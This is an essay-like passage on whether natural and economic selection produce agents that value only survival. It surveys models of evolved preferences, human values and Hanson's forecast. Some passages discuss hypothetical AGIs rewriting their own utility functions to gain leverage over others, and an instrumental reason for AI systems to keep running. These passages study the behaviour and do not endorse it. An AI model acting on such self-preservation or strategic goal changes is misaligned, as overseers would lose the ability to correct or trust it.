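Oprea compared two sets of parameters. In the first, the policy with the highest expected earnings also gave a high rate of survival, and subjects moved decisively towards it. In the second, maximizing expected earnings conflicted sharply with surviving, and subjects persistently kept too much cash in reserve, which improved their chances of survival but lowered their expected earnings.

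A dislike of uncertain earnings cannot explain this hoarding. Oprea calculated how variable total earnings would be for each level of cash at which a subject might start to withdraw. The levels that subjects typically chose near the end of the experiment made earnings more variable than the best policy would have.

The subjects may have valued their firm's survival for its own sake, or they may have been following a rule such as "avoid bankruptcy", which works well when survival and earnings go together. The experiment does not show that selection favours hoarding, because hoarders could not displace anyone. In Dutta and Radner's market, hoarders would tend to last longer than profit maximisers, as long as investors still financed them.

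### When rivals react

Profit maximisers face a different problem if firms are large enough to affect the market price. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, argues that a firm can gain from spite, by giving up some profit to cost its rivals more. Suppose two firms make the same product at 12 dollars a unit, and the price in dollars is 24 minus the total number of units they make. If both maximise profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16 dollars. If one firm makes 6 units while the other still makes 4, the price falls from 16 dollars to 14. The first firm's profit drops to 12 dollars, but the second's drops to 8. If the less profitable firm fails first, overproduction helps the larger producer survive.

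It can even raise profit if the rival knows about it in advance. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) describes a 1987 model by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in which owners choose what to reward their managers for. In the example above, suppose one owner publicly offers a bonus that depends three quarters on profit and one quarter on sales revenue. The manager will make 6 units. The rival, knowing this, does best to cut its output to 3, so the first firm earns 18 dollars, more than it would with a manager who cared only about profit.

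If both owners can do this, each settles on a weight of 80% for profit. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns about 11.5 dollars, less than the 16 it would earn if neither manager cared about sales. Competition has changed the managers' goals, much as it changed the height of Dawkins's trees.

### A taste for rejecting unfair offers

Similar reasoning applies to the tastes that people inherit or learn. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the standard method in 1992. Each type of person has a utility function and chooses whatever maximises it. The outcome also gives each person a material payoff, such as food or money, and the types with higher average material payoffs leave more copies in the next generation. A type can therefore spread even if its utility function places no value on material payoffs.

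Suppose people meet in pairs to divide 10 dollars. One of them, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, either 5 dollars or 1 dollar. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Everyone is equally likely to play either role, and at first everyone wants only money. Responders accept 1 dollar because it is better than nothing, so proposers offer 1 dollar and keep 9. The average payoff is 5 dollars.

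Now a few people appear who hate unfair offers so much that they would rather get nothing than accept 1 dollar. Proposers can see this and offer them 5, so these people never have to refuse an offer. They earn 9 dollars as proposers and 5 as responders, an average of 7, so their type spreads. Once everyone has the taste, a person without it would earn 5 dollars as a proposer but only 1 as a responder, so the taste persists.

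The result changes if nobody can see who has the taste. When the taste is rare, a person who hates unfair offers is offered 1 dollar, refuses it, and averages 4.50 dollars over the two roles, so selection removes the taste in a large population. If more than four ninths of people had it, however, proposers would find it safer to offer everyone 5 dollars, and the taste would cost nothing.

Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler showed in a similar game that even a hidden taste can spread in a very small population. Refusing costs the responder 1 dollar and the proposer 9. With these payoffs and fewer than ten people, the others lose more on average than the person who refuses, much as a firm that overproduces can hurt a rival more than itself.

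Someone who only appeared to have the taste would benefit as much as someone who had it. Alger and Weibull raise this problem of mimicry and mention the reply that signs such as blushing or uncontrollable anger are hard to fake. They know of much less work on cases where people can see one another's preferences only imperfectly.

When players can see each other's preferences, a desire for material payoff alone is unstable in almost every game. Altruism tends to replace it if one person's effort makes another's more worthwhile, as in hunting large animals together, and spite if it makes another's less worthwhile, as when people gather scarce food.

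Selection may also preserve more than one utility function. Suppose pairs of players compete for something worth 4. If both are aggressive, each loses 1. If only one is aggressive, that player takes all 4, and if neither is, each gets 2. Some players always want to fight, while others want the highest payoff and give way when they see they are facing a fighter. A population with ten fighters for every three flexible players is stable, and each type earns about 0.15 on average. In a population of only flexible players, the average would be 0.67.

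### What if others did the same?

Alger and Weibull's own theorem comes closest to the kind of convergence that the survival-only claim requires. It allows a very wide range of utility functions and assumes that preferences are hidden and the population is very large. For games between two people, the winning utility function is

(1 − k)π(x, y) + kπ(x, x).

Here x is what the agent does, y is what the other person does, and π(x, y) is the agent's material payoff. The term π(x, x) is the payoff the agent would get if the other person did the same as the agent, and k, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to that payoff. An agent with k = 0 cares only about its own material payoff, while an agent with k = 1 cares only about the payoff it would get if both acted alike. The k = 1 case resembles Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles everyone could follow.

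Selection favours the k that equals the probability that someone with a rare new preference will meet another person who has it. This probability is close to zero if people meet at random, so selection then favours material self-interest. It can be much higher if people mostly meet relatives or neighbours. The probability is about one half if a rare gene causes the preference and siblings interact only with each other.

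Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 3. If k = ½, an agent whose partner helps gets a utility of 2 from helping too. Not helping gives it a utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, because its payoff is 3 when only the partner helps and 0 when neither does. The agent therefore helps, as it would for any k greater than one third.

The calculation also shows why other types cannot invade. A rare person who never helped would meet helpers half the time and other non-helpers half the time, earning 1.5 on average, compared with 2 for the helpers. The utility function equals the payoff that a rare newcomer would earn from each way of acting, so agents who maximise it are already doing what would be best for a newcomer.

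This theorem supports convergence, but on a goal that includes a concern for what would happen if others acted in the same way, which is a value other than survival. The theorem also establishes that the winning type is stable only against types that behave differently. Someone who helped a sibling out of love would get the same payoff as someone who helped after working out π(x, x), so selection in this model could not favour one motive over the other.

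*Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2019) replaces the abstract meeting probability with small groups linked by migration, like the bands in which early humans probably lived. It defines a person's fitness as the expected number of people in the next period who got their trait from that person, including that person if still alive. Selection then favours people who act as if they valued both their own fitness and what it would be if others in the group acted the same way.

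When the same people's goals are described in terms of food or money, a third motive usually appears. If groups rarely fight, people compete mainly with their neighbours for places in the group, and selection favours some spite towards them. A higher risk of war between groups weakens the spite, and above a critical level selection favours altruism. The goal that evolves therefore depends on how often groups fight, even though selection rewards the same thing in every version of the model.

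### Regret as a goal

All these results concern one game at a time. Galeazzi and Franke (2015), in *Smart Transformations*, asked which goals do best across thousands of randomly generated two-player games with two actions per player. Some agents aimed to maximize their payoff. Others aimed to minimize their regret, which is the difference between the payoff they got and the best they could have got given what the other player did.

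Suppose that hunting deer yields a payoff of 10 if the other player also hunts deer and 0 otherwise, while hunting hares always yields 1. An agent has no idea what the other player will do and wants to make its worst outcome as good as possible. If it judges outcomes by payoff, it hunts hares, because that guarantees 1 while hunting deer could yield 0. If it judges them by regret, it hunts deer, because the most it could miss out on is 1, compared with 9 if it hunted hares.

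When all agents chose in this cautious way, minimising regret was the only stable goal of the four Galeazzi and Franke compared. The others were maximising payoff, altruism and a desire to beat the other player. Agents who assigned probabilities to the other player's actions made the same choices whether they cared about payoff or regret. But selection still favoured minimising regret if agents lacked such probabilities in as few as 1% of encounters. Although reproduction always depended on payoff, aiming at payoff was not the best way to get it. These results cover one narrow class of games, and agents who could learn what others usually do would have less need to minimise regret.

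### Agents that can rewrite their goals

Agents in these models cannot choose their own utility functions. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider agents that can, namely artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are hypothetical machines with broad intellectual abilities. An AGI would usually have a reason to keep its goal. One that wanted only to make paperclips would judge a new goal by how many paperclips it led to, and would normally find that keeping the old goal led to more.

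An AGI can still benefit from changing its goal if other agents can see the change. Suppose an AGI that values paperclips must agree with another agent on how to split 100 dollars, or both get nothing. If the AGI visibly gives itself a strong aversion to any share below 80 dollars, it will probably get 80, which it can spend on paperclips. If both agents do this, neither gets anything.

Miller and colleagues then imagine many AGIs with the same technology competing for scarce resources. The AGIs do not cooperate to limit the competition, and any that falls slightly behind dies. Each AGI's utility function puts a share p of its weight on goals that influence how others treat it, such as loyalty to allies or revenge on enemies, and the rest on its original goal. If a higher p always brings more resources, AGIs with a lower p die out and p approaches 1. The survivors might then have nearly the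 same utility function, though Miller and colleagues call this "merely a possibility".

They give several reasons why it might not happen. The agents might agree to limit p, or different environments might favour different utility functions. Aggressive and passive agents might coexist, as fighters and flexible players do. An agent that initially wanted paperclips might accept only changes that led to more of them, so its utility function would always give paperclips some weight. Allies might also adopt part of each other's goals.

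Much of the conclusion also follows directly from the assumption that a higher p always brings more resources. If raising p above 60% brought no further gain, for example, agents could keep 40% of the weight on whatever they originally wanted.

Miller and colleagues describe the utility function that would win as "optimized for survival", meaning that it helps an agent survive, whether or not the agent values survival. An agent that valued only its own survival would desert an ally as soon as loyalty became dangerous, and any agent that could inspect its utility function would know this. In their example, two agents hold loyalty as a terminal value, and the one that gives 51% of its weight to not betraying friends is a more attractive ally than the one that gives 50%. In a world where agents can read one another's goals and need allies to stay alive, competition would therefore eliminate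 pure survival-maximisers along with agents that cared only about paperclips.

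## Human beings: many evolved values instead of one

Human beings understand natural selection, so they are better able than a salmon or a seed to adopt survival as a goal. If evolution tends to produce survival-maximisers, people should be among the most likely examples. They would qualify if survival, their own or their genes', were the only thing they valued for its own sake.

People don't act as if survival were all they valued. They climb mountains, smoke, and run into burning houses to save their children. Studies of American wages suggest that a typical worker will accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year for roughly 1,000 dollars. Someone who valued only survival would refuse that job unless spending the money could lower their risk of death by more than the job raised it.

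People don't value only the survival of their genes either. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that before the twentieth century nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of its genes that an individual adds to the next generation through its own offspring and through its relatives. Most people who now understand the concept ignore it when they decide how to live. A healthy man who wanted only to spread his genes would donate sperm as often as clinics allowed, and would probably pay to do so.

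### Organisms that execute adaptations

In the late 1980s, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby began to argue that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce, and it keeps operating whether or not it still helps. According to a comment on Nate Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), biologists had often modelled animals as if they maximised inclusive fitness, but only the most naive assumed that animal brains represented inclusive fitness.

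In Tooby and Cosmides's view, the brain contains many mechanisms that respond to things that used to correlate with reproductive success, such as food, mates, territory and kin. None of them has to respond to reproductive success itself, which would be difficult because a meal's effect on how many grandchildren someone has may not appear for 40 years, while its taste is immediate.

Organisms that execute adaptations don't necessarily pursue fitness in unfamiliar situations. A person who first hears of the contraceptive pill, for example, doesn't search for the way of using it that leads to the most descendants. A common objection is that this confuses how an organism works with why it works that way, and that executing adaptations may simply be how organisms pursue fitness. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only executed instructions, but it makes sense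 to say that it was playing to win. Unlike that person, however, Deep Blue still searched for moves that led towards a win in positions that nobody had ever played, because its program scored positions by how favourable they were.

Tooby and Cosmides also held that a goal such as having as many offspring as possible is probably impossible to build into any computing system. Yudkowsky accepts their main thesis but not this stronger claim.

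### A planner that evolution could not build

Yudkowsky imagines a creature that cares only about inclusive fitness. It would eat because it had worked out that reproduction requires food, and would give up sweets as soon as they did more harm than good. A grandmother of this kind would look after her grandchildren until she became so ill that she took more from the family than she contributed, and would then kill herself.

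Yudkowsky argues that a creature without a separate drive to eat would still eat if it wanted to reproduce and knew that it would otherwise starve. He also argues that it would explore, even without enjoying it, if it knew that aimless exploration often turns up useful facts. In principle, then, one goal and enough knowledge could replace all the separate drives. The knowledge would have to be extensive, since biologists have only recently understood many of the causes of reproductive success, but the creature could be born with it.

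Yudkowsky explains historically why no such creature exists. For millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences, brains learned from rewards. An animal that liked the taste of apples only had to learn how to get more of them. It did not have to foresee that sugar eaten in autumn would turn into fat that kept it alive through the winter to mate in spring. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things that already felt rewarding. Replacing those rewards with a single goal would have meant redesigning the whole mind at once, and selection can't do that, because it works through small changes that each have to be useful when they appear. Humans therefore ended up with many separate values, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

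This account of the order of events is plausible, but it does not rule out a gradual route to a single goal. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection might produce true fitness-maximisers, and the economist Robin Hanson forecasts that later minds will reach such a goal. Even so, that goal would not be survival. Yudkowsky writes that selection favours no quality, "not even survival", except insofar as it increases reproductive fitness.

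### Why people enjoy food instead of merely using it

Yudkowsky blames humans' many desires mostly on evolution's stupidity. Several economists have argued that a clever designer might also have given humans many desires. They model selection as the owner of a firm and the individual as its manager, who knows more about daily conditions. In these models, "Nature" knows a fact if it has held long enough for inherited tastes to reflect it.

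The argument, as Robson and Robalino present it, has four steps.

1. For thousands of generations, ancestors who ate a varied diet left more offspring. Inherited tastes can reflect this.
2. The best places to find each food differ from valley to valley and change too quickly for instinct to keep up. The individual can see where they are.
3. A fixed instinct to fish at a certain kind of river bend would waste what the individual can see. Leaving the individual to discover whether fish is good for it would waste what its ancestors went through.
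4. The efficient design therefore gives the individual a taste for each food and leaves it to work out how to get them.

An individual wants food for its own sake, although food affects selection only by helping the individual have offspring. Robson and Robalino argue that an individual who wanted only offspring could not learn which foods help, because it has too few offspring to learn from.

Suppose an animal has to settle on one of two foods. Food A leads to two offspring two times in three and one offspring otherwise. Food B leads to two offspring one time in three and one offspring otherwise. An animal that cares only about offspring tries each food once, counts the results, and sticks with the better one, choosing at random if they tie. A does better with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The foods tie with probability 4/9, and the animal picks A in half of those cases, which brings A's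 total to 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. The animal therefore settles on the worse food one time in three.

An animal born with a taste for A never makes this mistake. After the trial period, its type averages 1.67 offspring, 7% more than the 1.56 averaged by the type that experiments. If this advantage recurs in every generation, the type with the taste will outnumber the other by about 1,000 to one after 100 generations. An experimenter could cut its chance of error to about 1% by trying each food 20 times, but by then it would have had about 60 offspring.

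Here the animal with a single goal loses, even though it aims at exactly what selection favors. This counters the survival-only argument's assumption that every extra terminal value is a disadvantage.

### Combining ancestral and personal evidence

In the example with two foods, inherited taste alone determines the choice. More often, the individual also knows something useful. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) work out how a utility function can combine Nature's information with the individual's own. They prove that when the individual lacks Nature's information, a utility function that values only offspring is almost never the best design.

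Suppose an animal's fitness falls in proportion to the square of the difference between the fat it eats each day and the ideal amount. Ancestral experience gives an estimate of 50 grams for the ideal, with a typical error of 10. The animal's own experience gives an estimate of 90 grams, with a typical error of 20. The variances are therefore 100 and 400, so the ancestral estimate deserves four times as much weight.

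| What guides the animal | Amount it eats | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evidence only | 90 grams | 400 |
| Ancestral experience only | 50 grams | 100 |
| Both, weighted by precision | 58 grams | 80 |

An animal that wants only offspring, and knows nothing of its ancestors' experience, eats 90 grams. Selection can bring it to 58 by changing what it wants. If x is the amount it eats and y is its fitness, the required utility function is

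y − 4(x − 50)².

The second term is a dislike of eating much more or less than 50 grams. The animal doesn't need to know where this dislike came from. It maximises its utility using only its own evidence, and the dislike shifts its choice to the amount that all the evidence supports.

This argument assumes that selection can shape tastes more easily than beliefs. An animal that wanted only offspring, but was born believing that the ideal amount is probably near 50 grams, would also eat 58. Rayo and Robson dismiss such inborn knowledge as unrealistic. They also concede that more direct methods could in theory have given the same result, so the use of tastes may have been "harmless phylogenetic happenstance". Their model therefore shows that intermediate tastes can be as good as any other design, but not that evolution had to use them.

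The two designs lead to different behavior when the animal gets better information. Suppose a reliable medical test shows that the right amount for this animal is 90 grams. The animal with the inborn belief changes its mind and eats 90. The animal with the taste still eats 58, because its dislike of departing from 50 is a preference, which the test result doesn't change. People who know what sugar does to them and still want dessert are like the second animal.

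Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels published a related model in 2006, in which both Nature and the individual have useful information. As Rayo and Robson describe it, the individual would ideally maximise expected fitness, but the model focuses on second-best designs, which lead to biased behaviour.

### A utility function that keeps moving

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, explain why even tastes may not stay fixed. Selection has had no time to attach a reward to buying breakfast at a drive-through restaurant, but it can reward the relief of hunger that follows. They add that the brain can produce only so much pleasure or displeasure, and that it makes mistakes when two options feel almost equally good.

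Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and a person can't reliably distinguish options whose utilities differ by less than 0.01. If the scale has to cover incomes from 0 to 1,000, the person will confuse incomes that differ by less than 10. If it covers only the person's usual range, from 100 to 200, differences of 1 become noticeable. But if the person moves somewhere with incomes between 500 and 600, the scale has to move too, or all incomes there will feel equally wonderful.

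Robson and Samuelson argue that this works only if people don't foresee the adjustment, because foreseeing it would distort their earlier choices. They use this lack of foresight to explain why, as psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found, people who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, even though Californians are no happier than anyone else. If the model is right, selection has given people one utility function for choosing a future and another for living in it. Under these limits, an agent that kept the same utility function all its life would make more mistakes.

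### Contraception and falling birth rates

Tastes that once led people to have children do not always do so now. The United Nations estimates that the average number of children per woman fell from about 5 in the 1960s to about 2.2 in 2024. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. In South Korea, the figure for 2024 was 0.75. If that continued without migration, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before.

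Much of the fall in fertility took place while people were getting richer, so lack of food or shelter can't explain why families in rich countries have two children instead of six. Rayo and Robson regard this as evidence that people readily give up expected offspring to consume more of other things.

Having fewer children could still increase long-run fitness if each child had more children of its own. Anna Goodman and colleagues tested this in 2012 with records of about 14,000 people born in the Swedish city of Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. Children from smaller families did better at school and earned more, but their parents ended up with fewer descendants, so small families did not increase long-run fitness, at least in this population.

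Even before the pill, people did not always want as many children as possible. Foragers who have to carry their infants from camp to camp often have smaller families than farmers, whose children can soon help with the work. Some parents limited numbers by infanticide. The anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy reported in 1984 that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in it. Such decisions may sometimes have raised fitness by protecting older children, but they still show that parents weighed a new child against other things.

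The desire for children has not disappeared. In a 2022 survey in Michigan, 22% of adults neither had children nor wanted any, while the other 78% had them, wanted them, or were undecided. Contraception has made it easier to satisfy a desire for sex without having children, and people who want both can now decide how much weight to give each.

### Will selection reverse the fall?

If people who want large families pass on this desire, their descendants should make up a growing share of the population. Suppose that of every ten women, two have no children, three have one, three have two, and two have three. They have 15 children, an average of 1.5 each. But the average child comes from a family with 2.2 children, because large families contribute more children. If daughters on average inherit a fifth of this difference of 0.7, through genes or upbringing, the next generation will have 1.64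 children each. If fertility rose by the same amount every generation, it would pass 2.1 in the fifth, after about 150 years.

Jason Collins and Lionel Page added heritable fertility to the United Nations' population model in 2019 and forecast a larger world population than the UN did. Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist had shown in 2014 that low fertility can nonetheless persist if new ways of life that lead to small families keep appearing quickly enough. So far, continued low fertility fits the evidence better than a recovery, since birth rates in most countries have kept falling. But a few decades is a very short time for selection, and larger social changes could easily hide a small upward pressure on fertility.

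There is evidence that selection can act on human reproduction within a few generations. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues found that the average age at first birth among women on the Canadian island of Île aux Coudres fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years, and they attributed much of the change to genes. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants associated with long schooling had fewer children, and that these variants became slightly rarer during the twentieth century.

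Neither study suggests that people are coming to value the survival of their genes. Selection for larger families could favour a love of babies, early marriage, a dislike of studying or carelessness with contraceptives. It could also favour a religion. About 400,000 Amish people live in North America, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. If that growth continued for two centuries, there would be about 400 million. The Amish have large families, but they also value worship, humility and a life without cars, and those values would spread with them.

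### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell draws a more favourable conclusion from human history in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* summarises the argument he is answering: people evolved under pressure to maximise genetic fitness but do not try to maximise it, so an AI system might also fail to want what its training rewarded.

Cannell replies that reproductive success is what matters. There are about 8 billion humans and at most 300,000 chimpanzees, their closest relatives, a ratio of more than 25,000 to one. He adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of some that did. He also thinks many people have wanted something very close to fitness, and cites the nobility's obsession with bloodlines and the old command to be fruitful and multiply. If other drives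 too often failed to lead to reproduction, the genes of such people would spread.

Cannell's critics object that he is using the wrong measure, because selection favours genes that outdo their rivals, even in a species that is dying out. He answers that selection also acts between groups and species, but the critics are probably right that selection at those levels is much weaker, as Williams also thought.

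A species' evolutionary success does not reveal its members' motives. Cattle are more successful than people by total body mass, but that is because farmers breed them for food, and it is not evidence that cows want descendants.

Soares uses thought experiments to distinguish what evolution selected for from what people want. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with reasoning that served the same purposes better, such as leading you to safe places with plenty of food, without making you less attractive to mates. An agent that cared only about fitness, or only about survival, would accept. Soares would refuse, and expects most readers to do the same. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children could live on without genomes. These thought experiments rely on intuition, and people can be wrong about what they would do, but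 it is hard to believe that many parents would say yes.

Cannell's claim is more modest than his title suggests, because he counts a species as successful if it merely avoids extinction or something close to it. When a critic guessed that the future would contain about 1% of what a true fitness-maximiser could achieve, Cannell did not consider this a failure. He said the richest people in the world are not failures just because they have 100 billion dollars rather than 100 trillion. This standard may be fair for his argument about AI, but it is compatible with people spending a great deal of effort on things that do nothing for their genes.

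Others question whether fitness was ever a target that people could fail to meet. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets mainly the paler ones breed. One generation later, each copy of the gene for pale wings has left 45 copies on average, and each copy of its rival has left 32.5. These figures measure how strongly the breeder favoured pale wings, but the breeder was selecting for colour, not fitness. The objection is that selection similarly favoured particular human traits at particular times, including sexual desire, jealousy and love of children. People still have these traits and act on them, so on this view they have not departed from what selection favoured.

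The comparison with a breeder is incomplete because a breeder can simply decide to prefer dark moths, while natural selection favours a colour only if it helps moths breed. In the sooty cities of industrial England, dark moths spread because birds overlooked them and they lived to breed. When the air became cleaner, pale moths spread for the same reason. Success in breeding explains why the favoured colour changed, so fitness is more than a record of the result. But the objection is right that the moths inherited only a colour. People inherited a set of desires, none of which was for whatever selection would favour next.

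### Does the brain have a utility function at all?

The economists' models allow people to want many things but combine these wants into one utility function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) denies that evolution produced such a function. It borrows psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", an internal mechanism that rejects a harmful action before it can reduce an organism's chances of surviving or reproducing. For example, a bitter taste can make an animal spit out a berry that might otherwise poison it.

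Heylighen traces these selectors back to the first cells, whose membranes let food in and kept toxins out. Later selectors respond to more distant problems. Pain makes an animal pull away from thorns, while imagination lets it avoid the bush. Humans have added learned beliefs and social norms. The selectors form a nested hierarchy and work on different problems over different lengths of time. According to Heylighen, nothing combines their evaluations into a single number. When they conflict, something like a discussion takes place between them in conscious thought.

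His main reason is that a complete utility function would be impossible to compute. Even 24 yes-or-no considerations can combine in nearly 17 million ways, and real decisions involve many more than 24. This is a serious problem if every consideration changes the importance of every other. But if most of them simply add up, 24 weights are enough, and a rough total may serve an animal well.

Robson and Robalino hold almost the opposite view. They argue that utility exists as measurable activity in the brain and that this activity drives choice. A bird that sees both seeds and a hawk can't both feed and flee, so it has to weigh hunger against fear somehow. Heylighen can say that the stronger impulse wins without any common scale, but an observer could still describe the bird's choices with a utility function if they are consistent enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about what happens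 in the brain, which Heylighen's conceptual argument can't settle.

Heylighen also applies his account to language models, arguing that they have no drive to preserve themselves because people select them for usefulness, not survival. If he is right, they would not have inherited survival as a terminal value, but a system pursuing some other goal could still have an instrumental reason to keep running.

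Whichever view of the brain is right, the brain does not weigh options by their effect on survival. The closest thing people have to such a measure is fear, which responds to particular dangers instead of the overall risk of death. Rayo and Robson describe a hiker crossing Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where polar bears and rivers are the two main dangers. One encounter with a bear is more dangerous than one river crossing, but the hiker has to cross so many rivers that they pose the greater danger overall. The hiker still worries more about bears, whereas someone who valued only survival would worry more about rivers. Rayo and Robson suggest that ancestral experience gives clear guidance about large animals with fangs, but there are often good reasons to cross a river, and the hiker has to judge those on the spot.

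## Hanson's forecast: descendants who value descendants directly

People value many things besides survival and reproduction, but the economist Robin Hanson expects further selection to change that. In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicts that after enough further evolution our descendants will know, directly and abstractly, that they simply value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

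### Why a single abstract goal might win

Hanson argues that selection roughly favours behaviour that leaves more descendants in the long run. If we can describe a creature's brain as having beliefs and values, these should produce about the same actions as accurate beliefs combined with a desire for many descendants relative to rivals. But the match only has to hold in the environments where selection took place. Elsewhere, a collection of habits and tastes can go badly wrong, as a taste for ripe fruit can when sweets are plentiful. A creature that knew it wanted descendants could work out what to do in a place none of its ancestors had seen. Hanson therefore expects selection to favour this abstract goal where environments are diverse and keep changing, in artificial descendants as well as biological ones.

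How much change it takes for reasoning to win depends on how much reasoning slows reproduction. Suppose a type with good habits multiplies by 1 each generation in familiar conditions and by 0.95 in unfamiliar ones. A rival type that reasons from the abstract goal multiplies by 0.99 in both, because reasoning uses time and energy. If one generation in ten meets unfamiliar conditions, the habitual type multiplies by about 0.995 per generation in the long run and wins. If one in three does, that figure falls to about 0.983 and the reasoners win. The break-even point is about one generation in five.

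Reasoning also has to be reliable. In Rayo and Robson's model, an animal that wanted only offspring ate the wrong amount of fat because it could not draw on its ancestors' experience. The descendants Hanson forecasts could read what their ancestors learned, which animals cannot do, so knowledge that once had to be inherited as a taste could be held as a belief.

Hanson forecasts people who value having descendants and value survival only as a means to that. Such a person would accept an early death in return for enough extra descendants, as a salmon does without having any such goal. So if Hanson is right, selection does not end in survival-maximisers. But these people would also value love and music only as means to having descendants.

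"More descendants" is also only a rough description of what selection favours. An agent that maximised its expected number of descendants would make the same mistake as the desert annual that germinates every seed. Hanson mentions subtleties about risks that strike many descendants at once and about how much weight distant descendants get. He treats these as details, but for the desert annual such a detail determines whether it spreads or goes extinct. One commenter on Overcoming Bias adds that the right measure for genes is inclusive fitness, not the number of descendants, and that the measure for future beings depends on how they reproduce.

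Hanson says that people who keep other values must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining share of future behaviour, but he does not say that anyone ought to adopt the goal. For example, someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of having descendants leaves fewer people inclined to build bridges. He says the same of culture. If you make the colour purple more common, you gain nothing in evolutionary terms unless purple helps to spread the other things that made you promote it, such as your genes and habits. Otherwise purple will decline after its promoters do. This is a much stricter standard than Katja Grace's, by which a song could succeed just by lasting.

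### What the forecast takes for granted

Selection can favour the abstract goal only if some individuals have it and pass it on. Hanson (1997) had raised this problem long before in *Re: Evolved Preferences*, a message to a mailing list. He wrote that everything depends on whether a gene, or another carrier of inherited information, could specify a goal as abstract as dominating the population in the long run. He added that none had done so yet and that living things relied on more direct values instead. A designer could write such a goal into an artificial mind, so this obstacle may be smaller for artificial descendants.

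Their goals may instead vary too little. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, points out on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) that computers can compare redundant copies of a file and use error-correcting codes, so lasting mutations are far rarer than in living things. If a copying process gets one bit in ten billion wrong, a goal system of a billion bits has about a 10% chance of picking up an error each time it is copied. If the machine makes three independent copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, the chance falls to about 3 in 100 billion. Variation could still come from deliberate redesign or from founders with different goals, but a lineage that wanted to keep its goals could do so for a very long time.

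The forecast also requires enough generations. For people, 1,000 generations take 25,000 years, and the 1% advantage used at the outset would have to last through every change of government, religion and technology in that time. Software that copied itself once a day would go through 1,000 generations in less than three years.

The advantage must also come from the goal itself. Another commenter imagines a population split equally between two groups. Group A scores 10 out of 10 for wanting descendants and 2 for effectiveness, while group B scores 4 for wanting descendants and 8 for effectiveness. B outcompetes A, and by the time B makes up 95% of the population, the average desire for descendants has fallen from 7 to 4.3. Hanson could answer that a variant of B with a stronger desire will eventually appear and outcompete B. That is likely if wanting descendants more doesn't make B less effective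 and such variants keep arising.

The forecast also depends on competition continuing. Hanson sees no way to avoid this outcome except to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would take a strong government covering the whole civilisation. That would work only until the civilisation met others that were expanding through space, and he fears that a civilisation clinging to its old values would slowly decay. He doesn't think stopping evolution would be worth it.

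Weaker forms of control would not change Hanson's conclusion much. If a mob punished people who broke its rules, selection would favour pleasing the mob as a means to having descendants, and the same goes for winning the favour of a democracy or an autocrat. The result could differ if the authority could see people's motives. If a government could read minds and let only people who loved music for its own sake reproduce, someone who loved music merely as a way to get permission would not qualify. Hanson added a note to his post that allows for something like this. He wrote that there may be many possible equilibria, and that in some of them maximising reproduction might also maximise another set of values. He thought the conditions for such an equilibrium might be hard to maintain, and that the equilibrium itself might drift.

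Two more comments on the post question who would hold the predicted goal. One notes that if a separate entity makes all the individuals, rather than the individuals creating one another, it can leave out any interest in reproduction. The other expects most future agents to care mainly about copying themselves, but most resources to belong to agents that care about holding territory, much as gut bacteria outnumber the animal they live in. On that view, Hanson's forecast could hold for most agents but not for those that control most resources.

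The best objection is to the condition that different goals must lead to different behaviour. In his 1997 message, Hanson conceded that if more direct values turned out to be equivalent to the abstract one, evolution "may never go the final abstract step". Two weeks earlier, he had written on the same list that creatures do not even need foresight. They only need to make choices that end up valuing future payoffs, as children do when they spend nearly all their time developing abilities that pay off later. His models predicted growth as fast as possible. The 2021 post adds that in varied environments only creatures with the abstract goal will keep finding the fastest way to grow, so it matters whether creatures with other goals could find it too.

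### Spreading first and enjoying later

Shulman had argued in a 2012 post on Reflective Disequilibrium that they could. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. One might expect the Locusts to take nearly everything, because they devote no resources to happiness.

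However, the Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly top speed if they wait to produce happy lives until they have reached the most distant accessible galaxies. Both civilisations would send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Such a probe needs an artificial intelligence, star maps and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guesses that instructions about what to do after the expansion would add about a billionth to this. Since the engines, fuel and factories would weigh far more than the data, he estimates that the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would then travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years in the time the Locusts travelled 10,000,000,000.

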